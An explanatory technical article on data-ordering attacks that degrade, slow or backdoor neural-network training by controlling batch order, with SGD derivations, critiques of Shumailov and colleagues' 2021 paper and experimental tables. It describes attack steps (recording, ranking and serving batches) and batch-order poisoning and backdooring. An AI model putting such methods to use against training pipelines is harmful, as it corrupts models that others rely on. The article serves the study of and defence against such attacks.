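# Data-ordering attacks: manipulating SGD without altering training examples

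## What an attacker who controls only data order can do

A data-ordering attack targets a machine-learning model during training. The attacker leaves the training examples and labels unchanged, and controls only which examples the model sees together, in what order and, in some versions, how often. Neural networks learn through many small corrections, each computed from a small batch of examples, and the usual training method relies on those batches being chosen at random. An attacker who chooses them instead can make the network less accurate or slower to train and, with enough freedom, can plant a behaviour in it.

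*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021), introduced the idea. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they gave the example of a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system but also wants to be able to claim that it trained the system fairly. The company collects financial data that represent the whole population, then starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women from that data, relying on the lasting influence of the earliest examples. The researchers did not build such a system, and their experiments used small photographs and news articles.

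Few researchers have since studied data-ordering attacks. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tried a different ordering attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found a much weaker effect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers in machine-learning pipelines, also lists a 2026 paper by Jin and colleagues on backdoors through data ordering.

### Stochastic gradient descent

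A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. The loss measures how wrong the output is on a given example, and the goal of training is to lower the average loss over the training set. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small group of examples instead, called a batch, and updates the parameters by the rule

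θ′ = θ − η · g(θ)

where g(θ) is the gradient averaged over the batch at the current parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One pass over the training set is an epoch: 50,000 images in batches of 100 make 500 updates per epoch. Many implementations add momentum, which means that each step also carries along a fraction of the previous one.

"Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batch. If the training set divides into n equal batches with gradients g₁, g₂, … gₙ, and each batch has the same chance 1/n of coming next, then the expected gradient is

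E[g] = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

and the right-hand side is the gradient over the whole training set. So a uniformly drawn batch gives the true gradient on average. A single batch can still be a long way off. Shumailov and colleagues point out that several research fields already exploit this spread to make training better, by scheduling the batches that approximate the true gradient well. An attacker can use the same spread to do harm. They also observe that SGD assumes uniform random sampling, while in practice hardly anyone tests or enforces it.

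In a made-up example, a model with one parameter trains on six labelled photographs, three of cats (c1, c2, c3) and three of dogs (d1, d2, d3). At the current parameter value, the gradients are 5, 4 and 3 for the cats and −1, −2 and −3 for the dogs. The true gradient is the average of all six, which is 1. The gradients of the fifteen possible batches of two also average 1, but they range from −2.5 (d2 with d3) to 4.5 (c1 with c2). Some of these batches would push the parameter in the wrong direction, and others would push it several times too far.

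### The attacker's powers and their limits

The attacker sits between the stored dataset and the training loop, and controls only which genuine examples make up the next batch. It cannot edit examples, change labels or add data. It also cannot directly change the parameters, loss function, learning rate or network architecture. Every batch gradient is therefore an average of gradients from real, correctly labelled examples.

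Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three manipulations within those limits. Reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling regroups the examples into different batches, but each example still appears once per epoch. Replacement repeats or omits examples or whole batches. The table shows each manipulation applied to the six photographs.

| Arrangement | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch gradients | Average over the epoch |
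|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | c1, d2 | c2, d3 | c3, d1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 |
| Reordering | c3, d1 | c1, d2 | c2, d3 | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Reshuffling | c1, c2 | c3, d1 | d2, d3 | 4.5, 1, −2.5 | 1 |
| Replacement | c1, c2 | c1, c3 | c2, d1 | 4.5, 4, 1.5 | 3.33 |

(The gradients in the table all belong to one fixed parameter value. In real training each update changes the gradients that follow, which is why even plain reordering can matter.)

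The number of possible epochs grows quickly from row to row. With six examples in three batches of two, reordering allows 6 different epochs and reshuffling allows 90. Replacement allows 9,261, if a batch may hold the same photograph twice. A reshuffling attacker who opens with the two strongest cats, c1 and c2, gets a first gradient of 4.5, but can't use them again that epoch, and the four remaining photographs average −0.75. The photographs left over offset any skew the attacker creates early in the epoch. A replacement attacker can reuse photographs, and so can train on c1 and c2 at every step for as long as training lasts.

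The 2021 paper by Shumailov and colleagues misleadingly describes reshuffling as "changing the order of datapoints inside batches". Taken literally, that would do nothing, because the batch gradient is an average. Swapping c1 and d2 within their batch leaves the update unchanged, since (5 − 2)/2 equals (−2 + 5)/2. The paper's algorithm instead scores every example, sorts the whole collection by score and cuts the sorted list into new batches. The diagram matches the algorithm in labelling reshuffling "inter batch mixing", although it wrongly labels reordering "intra batch mixing", when reordering leaves the inside of each batch alone. The results also fit only the algorithm's version of reshuffling, because reshuffling did far more damage than reordering to the paper's image classifiers, and permuting the terms of a sum could not have caused that.

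### Replacement changes what the model trains on

In the last row of the table, c1 and c2 appear twice, while d2 and d3 never appear. The dataset on disk is still half cats and half dogs, but the model trains on five cats and one dog. The effective training distribution, meaning how often each example reaches the model, has shifted substantially even though no one has altered a photograph or a label. This is manipulation of selection, which goes beyond changing the order of the examples.

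The most striking results in Shumailov and colleagues' 2021 paper depend on what it calls batch replacement, in which the attacker picks examples without regard to how often each has already appeared. Batch-order poisoning (BOP) makes a model misclassify one chosen input. Batch-order backdooring (BOB) makes it misclassify any input that carries a trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds at test time. Both work by picking genuine examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. The paper's attacks that reduce accuracy or delay training instead use reordering and reshuffling, where each example keeps its normal share of the epoch.

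The paper's abstract does not distinguish reordering data from replacing it, and says the attacks "only change the order in which data are supplied to the model". Elsewhere, the paper lists four variants of the attack (presumably including replacing single examples and replacing whole batches) and says that only two of the four use the whole dataset without oversampling. The paper therefore supports the conclusion that an attacker who controls only the order of the data can harm training. The backdoor experiments did not test the stronger claim that such an attacker can implant a backdoor.

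### Neighbouring attacks, and one neighbouring technique

Data poisoning, the older and better-known way to attack training, changes the dataset. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) defines it as an attack in which the attacker adds examples to the training set to manipulate the model's later behaviour. Other versions alter existing examples. An attacker might paint a red pixel above every tank in the training photographs so that the model later mistakes other objects under a red pixel for tanks. Both methods leave changes in the dataset that an inspector could in principle find.

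Li and colleagues tested both poisoning and an order-only attack, and their headline result comes from the poisoning. When they added 200 synthetic images to the 60,000 in MNIST and let the learner shuffle everything, accuracy fell from about 96% to between 86% and 88% in most conditions. Their order-only attack, which moves up to 100 chosen images to the front of the training set, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

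Unlike a data-ordering attack, clean-label poisoning requires the attacker to craft training images. "Clean" describes only the labels, which look right to a human because the attacker does not control labelling. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the poison images as perturbed pictures that appear unmodified and correctly labelled. Shafahi and colleagues needed just one such image to control a classifier's decision on a chosen input when the victim reused a pretrained network, and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

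Adversarial initialisation changes a model's parameters before the first update and leaves the data alone. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes two possible aims for the attacker, a drastic loss of accuracy or a longer training time, and data-ordering attacks share both. The method exploits ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones. The attacker rearranges the initial weights of two consecutive layers, concentrating the low ones where they make most units output zero. A unit stuck at zero passes back no gradient to learn from. With typical random weights, a strong enough rearrangement disables practically all the units and makes training impossible. Li and colleagues wanted to use data order to push ReLU units towards the same failure from an ordinary initialisation.

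Curriculum learning schedules training examples, classically from easy to difficult, to help the model. This purpose distinguishes it from a data-ordering attack, which also works by controlling the order of examples. Shumailov and colleagues took their sorting rules from the curriculum learning literature, and they single out anti-curriculum learning, which puts the hard examples first, as particularly close to their reordering attack.

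*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) draws a different line, between curricula and ordering strategies. A curriculum varies which examples the model sees and when, while an ordering strategy presents the same examples the same number of times and varies only their sequence. This test is useful, but it divides the 2021 attacks. Reordering and reshuffling count as ordering strategies, while replacement counts as a curriculum.

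### How much the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read the victim model's parameters and compute its losses directly, while a black-box attacker has no access to the parameters and must estimate the losses. Shumailov and colleagues' black-box attacker uses a surrogate model, a separate and usually smaller network trained on the same batches as the victim, in the hope that examples hard for one network are also hard for the other.

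Shumailov and colleagues call this one of the strongest threat models in the literature, meaning that the attacker starts with no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. In a table comparing training-time attacks, they mark all three of their manipulations as needing no knowledge of the dataset or the model. The attacker needs no copy of the data in advance because it can record every example during the first epoch, but this requires a position in the training pipeline. Li and colleagues instead give their attacker the architecture, the parameters, the loss function and the training data from the start.

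### Degradation, slowing and implanting

A data-ordering attacker may want the finished model to be less accurate (degradation). The attacker may instead want training to take longer, so that the victim pays for more computation to reach the same accuracy (slowing), or want the model to learn a behaviour the attacker has chosen while otherwise working normally (implanting).

Degradation and slowing are hard to tell apart in practice, because the difference depends on when the victim stops training. An attack that wipes out several epochs of progress delays a victim who trains until accuracy recovers, but leaves a victim on a fixed training budget with a worse model. Li and colleagues, who trained for five epochs, acknowledge that a deficit at that point does not show that the model could never catch up.

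The literature classifies the same goals using two terms from computer security, integrity and availability, but uses them inconsistently. The US standards agency NIST has a general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attackers partly by whether they seek to violate availability, integrity or privacy. Shumailov and colleagues note that they depart from normal usage. They use availability to mean the availability of the training procedure, measured by how fast the model trains. They define integrity attacks as those that stop the model from learning its intended task or force it to learn an additional one. Under these definitions, slowing is an availability attack, and degradation and implanting are integrity attacks.

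The 2021 paper classes a model that ends up less accurate than it should be as a failure of integrity, although the same team's blog post lists "less effective" training under availability. Li and colleagues' 2026 paper also puts lower accuracy under availability, defining an availability attack as one that lowers accuracy and lengthens training.

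## How order changes the result of SGD, and how far

The previous section's table of cat and dog photographs left out how each update changes later gradients. In plain SGD, order alone affects the result only through those changes.

### Two batches in two orders

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and trains on two batches with losses

L₁ = (θ − 1)²/2 and L₂ = 3(θ + 1)²/2

Batch 1 pulls θ towards 1, and batch 2 pulls θ towards −1 with three times the strength. The gradients are θ − 1 and 3(θ + 1), so at the starting point θ = 0, g₁ = −1 and g₂ = 3. The second derivatives, the rates at which the gradients change with θ, are H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two orders give different final values of θ.

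| Order | θ after the first step | Gradient at the second step | θ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | −0.23 |
| 2, 1 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.17 |

If both gradients had kept their starting values, both orders would have ended at −0.1 × (−1 + 3) = −0.2. But in the order 1, 2, the first step moves θ by −ηg₁, which changes the second batch's gradient by −ηH₂g₁ and therefore the final position by η²H₂g₁ = −0.03. In the order 2, 1 the same reasoning gives η²H₁g₂ = +0.03. The gap between the two endpoints is

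θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ = η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂) = 0.01 × (−3 − 3) = −0.06

The formula is exact here because the losses are quadratic. For other losses, *Commutator Memory* (2026) gives the same expression with an error of order η³. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) requires that the losses be three times continuously differentiable near the starting point and that their second derivatives not change too abruptly there. When the model has many parameters, H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, and each product Hg is a vector. The difference H₂g₁ − H₁g₂ is a Lie bracket, a standard measure of how much the order of two motions matters.

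Because the gap scales with η², lowering the learning rate reduces the attacker's influence faster than it reduces the distance θ travels. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap shrinks a hundredfold, to −0.0006, while the distance shrinks only about tenfold.

### A whole epoch

The same argument extends to an epoch of N batches. With every g and H measured at the starting point θ,

θ_end = θ − η(g₁ + … + g_N) + η² Σ H_j g_k + O(N³η³)

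where the second sum runs over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Shumailov and colleagues take this expansion from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). To first order, an epoch of SGD equals one large step along the full gradient, whatever the order. Order enters only through the pairs. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for SGD in general.

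The first-order term stays the same under reshuffling too, since each example still contributes its gradient once (batch normalisation, discussed below, is an exception). Replacement changes the term. In the example above, an attacker who repeats batch 1 and leaves out batch 2 will take θ to 1 at any sensible learning rate, without needing the second-order term.

Random shuffling largely averages the order effect away, but an attacker who chooses the order prevents this averaging. Every sequence of batches has a reverse, and the mean of the two endpoints does not depend on which sequence came first. In the example, the mean of −0.23 and −0.17 is −0.2. A correction can remain after averaging, but *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) shows that it acts like a regulariser, a fixed extra term in the loss.

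The expansion shows where order affects the result, but it can't predict how large the effect was in the 2021 experiments. It is accurate only when ηN is small, because its error grows as (ηN)³. Shumailov and colleagues trained one of their image classifiers by SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, on 50,000 images in batches of 32. That makes N about 1,563 and ηN about 156, which is far too large for the first few terms to approximate the whole epoch reliably.

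### Momentum makes short-run order effects larger

Most neural networks are trained with an optimiser that keeps a memory of earlier gradients, such as SGD with momentum or AdamW. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, showed that with such an optimiser, the effect of data order is generally first-order in the learning rate. An early gradient stays in the memory and contributes to more parameter updates than a late one.

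In one common form of momentum, each step follows a running average of the gradients, m′ = βm + (1 − β)g. Over K steps, the gradient at position r has a total weight of 1 − β^(K−r+1). With β = 0.9 and two steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.19 and the second 0.10. With m starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the two-batch example now ends at −0.011 in the order 1, 2 and at −0.047 in the order 2, 1. The order that went further without momentum now goes less far. Cutting the learning rate tenfold shrinks the gap between the two endpoints only about tenfold.

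Sweeney confirmed the difference by replaying training from one saved state with the data in many orders. The variance of the results across orders grew as the fourth power of the learning rate for plain SGD and as its square for SGD with momentum. For AdamW, the measured exponent was 1.83.

This gives an attacker only limited help, at least with ordinary momentum. Part of a late gradient's effect comes after the window ends. With β = 0.9, all but the last 43 batches of an epoch have a weight above 0.99, so the first-order effect of ordering depends almost entirely on which batches come near the end.

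Sweeney also measured how much random order matters when fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for 512 AdamW steps. The experiment compared two mixtures of mathematics and code, each randomly shuffled 25 times. At the highest learning rate, the loss on held-out text varied between shuffles with a standard deviation of about 0.004. That was enough to change which mixture had the lower loss 44% of the time, but only because the two mixtures' losses differed by about 0.001. Because the shuffles were random, the experiment measured the ordinary spread, not the effect of the worst order an attacker could find.

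### What biased batches do to the convergence guarantee

Shumailov and colleagues also examine how an attack weakens a standard guarantee for SGD. Suppose that the curvature of the overall loss L never exceeds M, and write ∇L for the true gradient. One step along a batch gradient g then changes L by at most

−η ∇L·g + η²(M/2)‖g‖²

The first part is the progress made by moving downhill, and the second allows for overshooting. Under uniform sampling g equals ∇L on average, so the expected progress is η‖∇L‖². If the attacker's choice of batches shifts the average of g to ∇L + b, where b is the bias, the expected progress becomes η‖∇L‖² + η∇L·b. Adding this up over t steps and rearranging gives

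smallest E‖∇L‖² ≤ (L_start − L_min)/(ηt) + (Mη/2) E‖g‖² − E[∇L·b]

with the last two terms averaged over the steps. (The published derivation has a sign error in an intermediate line and leaves out a gradient symbol in the final one.)

Without bias, the last term is zero. Long training then makes the first term small and a low learning rate makes the second small, so the gradient must come close to zero at some point. An attacker can break this guarantee by choosing batches whose bias points against the true gradient, which makes −∇L·b positive. For the six cat and dog photographs, the true gradient was 1. The batch of d2 and d3 had a gradient of −2.5, so its bias is −3.5 and it adds 3.5 to the right-hand side.

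A larger upper bound means that the usual proof no longer rules out failure, but it doesn't prove that training goes worse. Shumailov and colleagues remark that the extra term does not depend on the learning rate or the length of training in any obvious way. This is a real threat with a replacement attacker, who can keep the bias pointing the same way throughout training. An attacker who must use every example once per epoch can't do this, because at fixed parameters the biases of all the batches sum to zero. The term fails to cancel completely only because the parameters move during the epoch, and they move less when the learning rate is smaller.

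### Sorting batches from high to low gradient

Shumailov and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns when sorting the batches makes the second-order term larger than random order does. It assumes a model with one parameter, in the limit of small steps. The batch gradients are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ, and every batch's curvature lies between positive numbers m and M. The attacker presents the batches from highest gradient to lowest.

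The theorem concerns the average of H_j g_k over all pairs in which k comes before j. In random order, the earlier gradient in a pair is μ on average, so the expected value of a product is at most μM. After sorting, the earlier gradient is always the larger of the two, and its average rises to μ + Kσ, where K is the expected value of the larger of two random draws, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The expected product is then at least (μ + Kσ)m. Sorting is certain to increase the second-order term if the lower bound for sorted batches reaches the upper bound for random ones:

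(μ + Kσ)m ≥ μM, or equivalently σ/μ ≥ (M/m − 1)/K

For normally distributed gradients, K = 1/√π, or about 0.56. σ must then be at least 1.77 times μ if the curvature varies by a factor of two between batches, and about 16 times μ if it varies by a factor of ten.

The printed theorem puts K on the wrong side of the inequality, as σ/μ ≥ K(M/m − 1). The proof and the paper's formula for normal gradients both lead to the version above. With normal gradients, the mistake makes the condition look π times easier to meet.

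The second-order term has a plus sign in the expansion, while the gradients push θ down. A larger term therefore means θ moves less far downhill during the epoch. In the two-batch example, the high-to-low order (2, 1) ends at −0.17 instead of −0.23, which is farther from the minimum of the average loss at −0.5.

The theorem is too weak to support Shumailov and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker "can break learning by appropriately changing the order of data". It compares one term of an expansion after one epoch, and doesn't cover accuracy on the training data or on new data. A shorter step downhill may slow training, or may even help if the learning rate was too high. The theorem also assumes positive curvature, but the losses of neural networks curve downwards in some directions. Finally, the theorem sorts by the gradient with its sign, whereas the attacks sort by loss, which takes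 less computation and stands in for the size of the gradient. Loss doesn't give the gradient's sign, so a photograph with a large loss may push a given parameter either way.

### Why larger batches weaken reordering

The theorem implies little about accuracy, but it helps explain why batch size matters. When each batch is a random mixture of examples, the spread σ shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so batches of 32 have a spread about 5.7 times smaller than single examples. The mean μ stays the same, so the ratio σ/μ falls and a reordering attacker has less variation to exploit.

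Reshuffling largely avoids this problem because sorting puts similar examples in the same batch, so the batch gradients keep much of the spread of the individual gradients. In the previous section's table, the batch gradients have a standard deviation of 0.41 in the random draw and 2.86 after reshuffling, about seven times as large, with the same mean. Shumailov and colleagues attribute the greater damage from reshuffling than from reordering to this difference. By the same logic, larger batches should give little protection against reshuffling until a batch holds a large part of the dataset.

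One experiment tested reordering on a very simple model, a straight line with two parameters, fitted by SGD to points from y = 2x + 17 plus random noise. With randomly drawn points, the fit reached the best solution. When the attacker sorted the points by their current error and fed them in one at a time, the parameters oscillated around the best solution without settling. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.000005 to 0.00005, made the intercept oscillate much more widely. With batches of four, the oscillations died down and the fit converged.

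So the vulnerability does not require a deep network, or a model with more parameters than data. It also varies with learning rate and batch size in the direction the theory predicts. But with batches of four, the experiment tested only reordering, where the attacker arranges ready-made batches. It leaves open whether reshuffling, where the attacker sorts the points before dividing them into batches, would have kept the oscillations going. With a batch size of one, the two attacks are the same. The experiment also used a constant learning rate, which makes a permanent oscillation much easier to produce.

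### Guarantees that hold for any order

Optimisation researchers studied badly ordered data long before anyone proposed it as an attack. The incremental gradient method cycles through the data in a fixed, unshuffled order, and proofs that it eventually converges date to the 1990s. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, gave bounds for any such order and noted that an adversary might have chosen the order.

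Their bound for the simplest case assumes that the curvature of every batch's loss lies between m and M, both positive, and that the learning rate is at most 1/M. Then after T epochs of N batches, the squared distance from the best parameters is at most

(1 − ηm)^(NT) × (initial squared distance) + η²MN²s²/m

where s² is the average squared size of the batch gradients at the best parameters. The first term dies away as training goes on. The second is an error floor that remains for as long as the learning rate stays constant.

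The two-batch example has such a floor. The average loss is lowest at θ = −0.5. If training keeps repeating the order 1, 2 at a learning rate of 0.1, the value of θ at the end of each epoch settles at −0.62. With the order 2, 1, it settles at −0.46. The order that came closer to the minimum after one epoch therefore ends up three times as far from it as the other, so an attacker who plans only one epoch ahead could choose the wrong order. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two orders settle at −0.511 and −0.496, both about ten times closer to the minimum than before. If the learning rate keeps falling slowly enough, both orders reach the minimum.

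Mishchenko and colleagues prove the bound for one order repeated in every epoch, but it also covers an attacker who reorders the data every epoch, because the proof treats one epoch at a time. The proof relies on the batch gradients at the minimum summing to zero over the epoch. Reordering and reshuffling both preserve that sum, so the bound holds for both, though for reshuffling s² must refer to the worst grouping the attacker can make. Under replacement the gradients no longer sum to zero, so the bound is no longer guaranteed.

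The guarantee covers where the victim's model ends up more than how long it takes to get there. The error floor is about N times higher for an arbitrary order than for random shuffling. At the minimum, the batch gradients cancel over a whole epoch but not over part of one. In a random order, their partial sums grow only roughly as √N. If an attacker puts all the positive gradients first, the sums grow in proportion to N, and the model moves much further from the minimum before the rest of the epoch brings it back. Once this error dominates, the victim may have to compute up to √N times as many gradients to reach a given accuracy, or about 40 times as many with the 1,563 batches of the earlier example. When all the losses have similar curvature, Mishchenko and colleagues' bound nearly matches a known lower limit, so a bad order does slow training that much on some problems. *Incremental Gradient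 Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (2025) reports that even a fixed order can converge slowly when training lasts only a few epochs on ill-conditioned problems, where the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others.

Experiments by Mishchenko and colleagues suggest that bad orders exist in real data but very rarely arise by chance. They trained logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on three public datasets with batches of 512 and a decreasing learning rate. Shuffling once at the start worked almost as well as shuffling before every epoch, while an unshuffled fixed order did much worse. They then drew 500,000 random orders of one dataset and concluded that the probability of drawing a bad one was negligible. That probability applies only when the shuffle is random, so it doesn't protect a victim when someone else controls the shuffle.

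For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, the guarantee is much weaker. It ensures only that the true gradient becomes small at some point during training, up to an error floor that again grows with η²N². The gradient can be small at a poor solution, and the theorem does not cover accuracy on new data. It also requires a learning rate below 1/(√8·NM), so with 1,563 batches and a learning rate of 0.1, M would have to be below about 0.002. The theorem also assumes plain SGD and smooth losses, whereas ReLU networks have kinks and are often trained with other optimisers. The damage that Shumailov and colleagues report for neural networks therefore does not contradict the theory, because their experiments did not satisfy its conditions.

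### Batch normalisation makes the grouping matter more

Batch normalisation, a layer found in many image classifiers, makes an example's gradient depend on the rest of its batch, not only on the example and the current parameters as assumed so far. For each feature, the layer subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the output for one photograph depends on which other photographs share its batch.

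In a made-up example, a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three dogs and 4, 5 and 6 on three cats. Normalising all six in one batch makes the dogs' values negative and the cats' positive, so the feature separates the two classes perfectly. If the attacker puts the dogs in one batch and the cats in another, both sets of values become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then receives identical inputs with different labels and can't learn anything from the feature, even though the attacker hasn't changed any images.

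With batch normalization, regrouping the examples changes the total gradient over an epoch even at fixed parameters. Reshuffling then has a first-order effect, which the expansion ruled out for networks without this layer, and the any-order guarantees no longer apply to it. Reordering intact batches leaves the first-order term unchanged, but it can still do harm at test time, when the layer normally uses running averages of the batch statistics. Those averages give the most weight to the latest batches, which are unrepresentative if the epoch was sorted.

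Wu, Yun and Sra (2023), in *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, studied the effect of grouping without an attacker by comparing a single shuffle, kept for every epoch, with a new shuffle before each epoch. For a linear network with batch normalisation, they proved that the single shuffle leads SGD to the minimum of a "distorted risk", a version of the loss that depends on how the shuffle grouped the examples. Reshuffling before each epoch tends to average out these distortions.

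Wu and colleagues trained linear networks of up to three layers for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The deeper networks consistently diverged with a single shuffle, meaning that their loss on the full training set grew instead of falling, but not with fresh shuffles. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the learning rate, momentum and batch size, but without batch normalisation the single shuffle no longer caused divergence. The single shuffle had a milder effect on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which still learned but more slowly in the late stages of training.

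These shuffles were random, so deliberately skewed batches could have a larger effect. An attacker who sorts by loss in every epoch also skews the batches in similar ways each time, so averaging over epochs may not cancel the skew. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, reshuffling did the most damage to ResNets, which contain batch normalisation layers, so this mechanism probably contributed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because reshuffling also lowered the accuracy of their text classifier, a simple network of averaged word embeddings and fully connected layers.

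## Sorting by loss to degrade or slow training

Shumailov and colleagues sort training data by loss, an easily computed proxy for gradient size, both to degrade models and to slow training. Nearly all the evidence that either attack works on neural networks comes from their experiments.

### Recording, ranking and serving the data

The attack begins with an honest epoch. The attacker passes every batch to the victim unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains the surrogate model on it. In each later epoch, the attacker

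1. runs every stored item through the surrogate and notes its loss;
2. sorts the items by loss;
3. waits for the training loop to request a batch, throws away the one the real sampler supplies, and serves the next one from the sorted list;
4. trains the surrogate on the same batch, so that its losses keep tracking the victim's.

The attacker stores whole batches for reordering and single examples for reshuffling, and ranks them only at the start of the epoch. Both networks keep changing until the next ranking, so the order is out of date for the later batches.

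A white-box attacker can skip the surrogate and sort by the victim's own losses. Shumailov and colleagues compared the two versions of reshuffling on CIFAR-10 and found that both greatly reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy, though the black-box results varied less. They regard their surrogate-based results as a lower bound on the attack's strength, because the surrogates never learned as well as the victims. The comparison can't really test that claim, because reshuffling had already pushed accuracy close to random guessing and a stronger attacker couldn't have lowered it much further.

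### Four ways to order eight examples

Shumailov and colleagues tried four sorting policies. Suppose that the surrogate ranks eight examples from 1 (lowest loss) to 8 (highest loss), and that the victim trains on batches of two. A reshuffling attacker would then serve these batches:

| Policy | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
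| High to low | 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Oscillating inward | 7, 8 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 1, 2 |

All four policies produce the same four batches in different orders. The inward policy alternates between the two ends of the ranking and finishes in the middle. The outward policy starts in the middle and finishes at the ends.

The table follows the paper's pseudocode, in which the attacker takes a whole batch from one end and then a whole batch from the other. The caption to the paper's diagram instead describes the inward policy as taking elements "one by one" from the two ends. That would pair 1 with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5, giving every batch the same average rank of 4.5. These batches would be more representative than random ones, so they would make a poor attack.

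A reordering attacker can only change the order of the batches that the sampler drew. If those were {1, 6}, {2, 4}, {3, 8} and {5, 7}, their average ranks would be 3.5, 3, 5.5 and 6. Low-to-high reordering would serve {2, 4} first and {5, 7} last, so the averages would run from 3 to 6, compared with 1.5 to 7.5 under reshuffling.

### Accuracy under attack

Shumailov and colleagues attacked three classifiers, all trained at a learning rate of 0.1:

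- On CIFAR-10, the victim was a ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The surrogate was LeNet-5, a much smaller and older image network.
- On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the victim was the larger ResNet-50, trained for 200 epochs by SGD with a momentum of 0.3. The surrogate was MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones.
- On AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, the victim was the word-embedding classifier mentioned above, trained for 50 epochs by plain SGD. The surrogate had a single fully connected layer.

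With batches of 32, they report the following test accuracies (in per cent):

| Attack | Policy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering | Low to high | 79.1 | 54.0 | 90.4 |
| Reordering | High to low | 79.7 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| Reordering | Oscillating inward | 78.2 | 51.8 | 91.1 |
| Reordering | Oscillating outward | 78.7 | 53.1 | 90.9 |
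| Reshuffling | Low to high | 30.1 | 20.5 | 59.3 |
| Reshuffling | High to low | 31.0 | 21.2 | 56.5 |
| Reshuffling | Oscillating inward | 28.9 | 31.4 | 89.2 |
| Reshuffling | Oscillating outward | 26.1 | 18.0 | 65.9 |

Each figure comes from the best epoch of a single run. According to the paper, the image classifiers trained on reshuffled data performed close to random guessing in almost all their other epochs, or about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

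In these results, reordering lowers accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the CIFAR-10 model and 22 to 24 for the CIFAR-100 model, but does not harm the news classifier. Shumailov and colleagues present the image results as proof of the attack's potency, arguing that "the attacker does nothing beyond changing the order of the batches".

### Most of the reordering damage disappears with fresh batches

In normal training, the sampler regroups the images every epoch, and the software crops and rotates each image at random. The network receives a slightly different version of every image each epoch, which makes it less likely to memorise the pixels. The attacker in these experiments also removed this variation by recording the batches after the random augmentation and then replaying them. From the second epoch to the hundredth, the CIFAR-10 victim model received the same pixels in the same groups.

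In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiments with an attacker who draws new data every epoch, so that both the groups and the augmentations change. The next table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, across all four policies and batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. (The ranges are recalculated from the reported accuracies, because some of the printed differences have the wrong sign or sit in the wrong row.)

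| Attack | Dataset | Frozen batches | Fresh data each epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | CIFAR-10 | −15.0 to −9.9 | −1.6 to +0.3 |
| Reordering | CIFAR-100 | −24.6 to −18.1 | −3.2 to +0.6 |
| Reordering | AGNews | −1.1 to +1.6 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Reshuffling | CIFAR-10 | −78.4 to −59.5 | −80.0 to −55.3 |
| Reshuffling | CIFAR-100 | −64.8 to −44.2 | −61.7 to −13.2 |
| Reshuffling | AGNews | −38.7 to −1.1 | −53.6 to −1.6 |

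With fresh data, reordering has no clear effect on any of the three classifiers. Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation of test accuracy at 1 to 3 points for the image tasks and up to 15 for the language task, so a loss of 1.6 or 3.2 points in one run could easily be chance. They acknowledge in the appendix that drawing new data has a significant impact and sometimes leaves the reordered model better than the baseline, but they report only the frozen-data results in the main text.

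The frozen results also seem to come from lost augmentation. The reordered CIFAR-10 models reached more than 99% accuracy on the training data, compared with 95.5% for the baseline, but did much worse on new images. A network that sees the same fixed pixels 99 times would probably memorise them in any order, but Shumailov and colleagues interpret the memorisation as the attack succeeding, since they set out to promote it.

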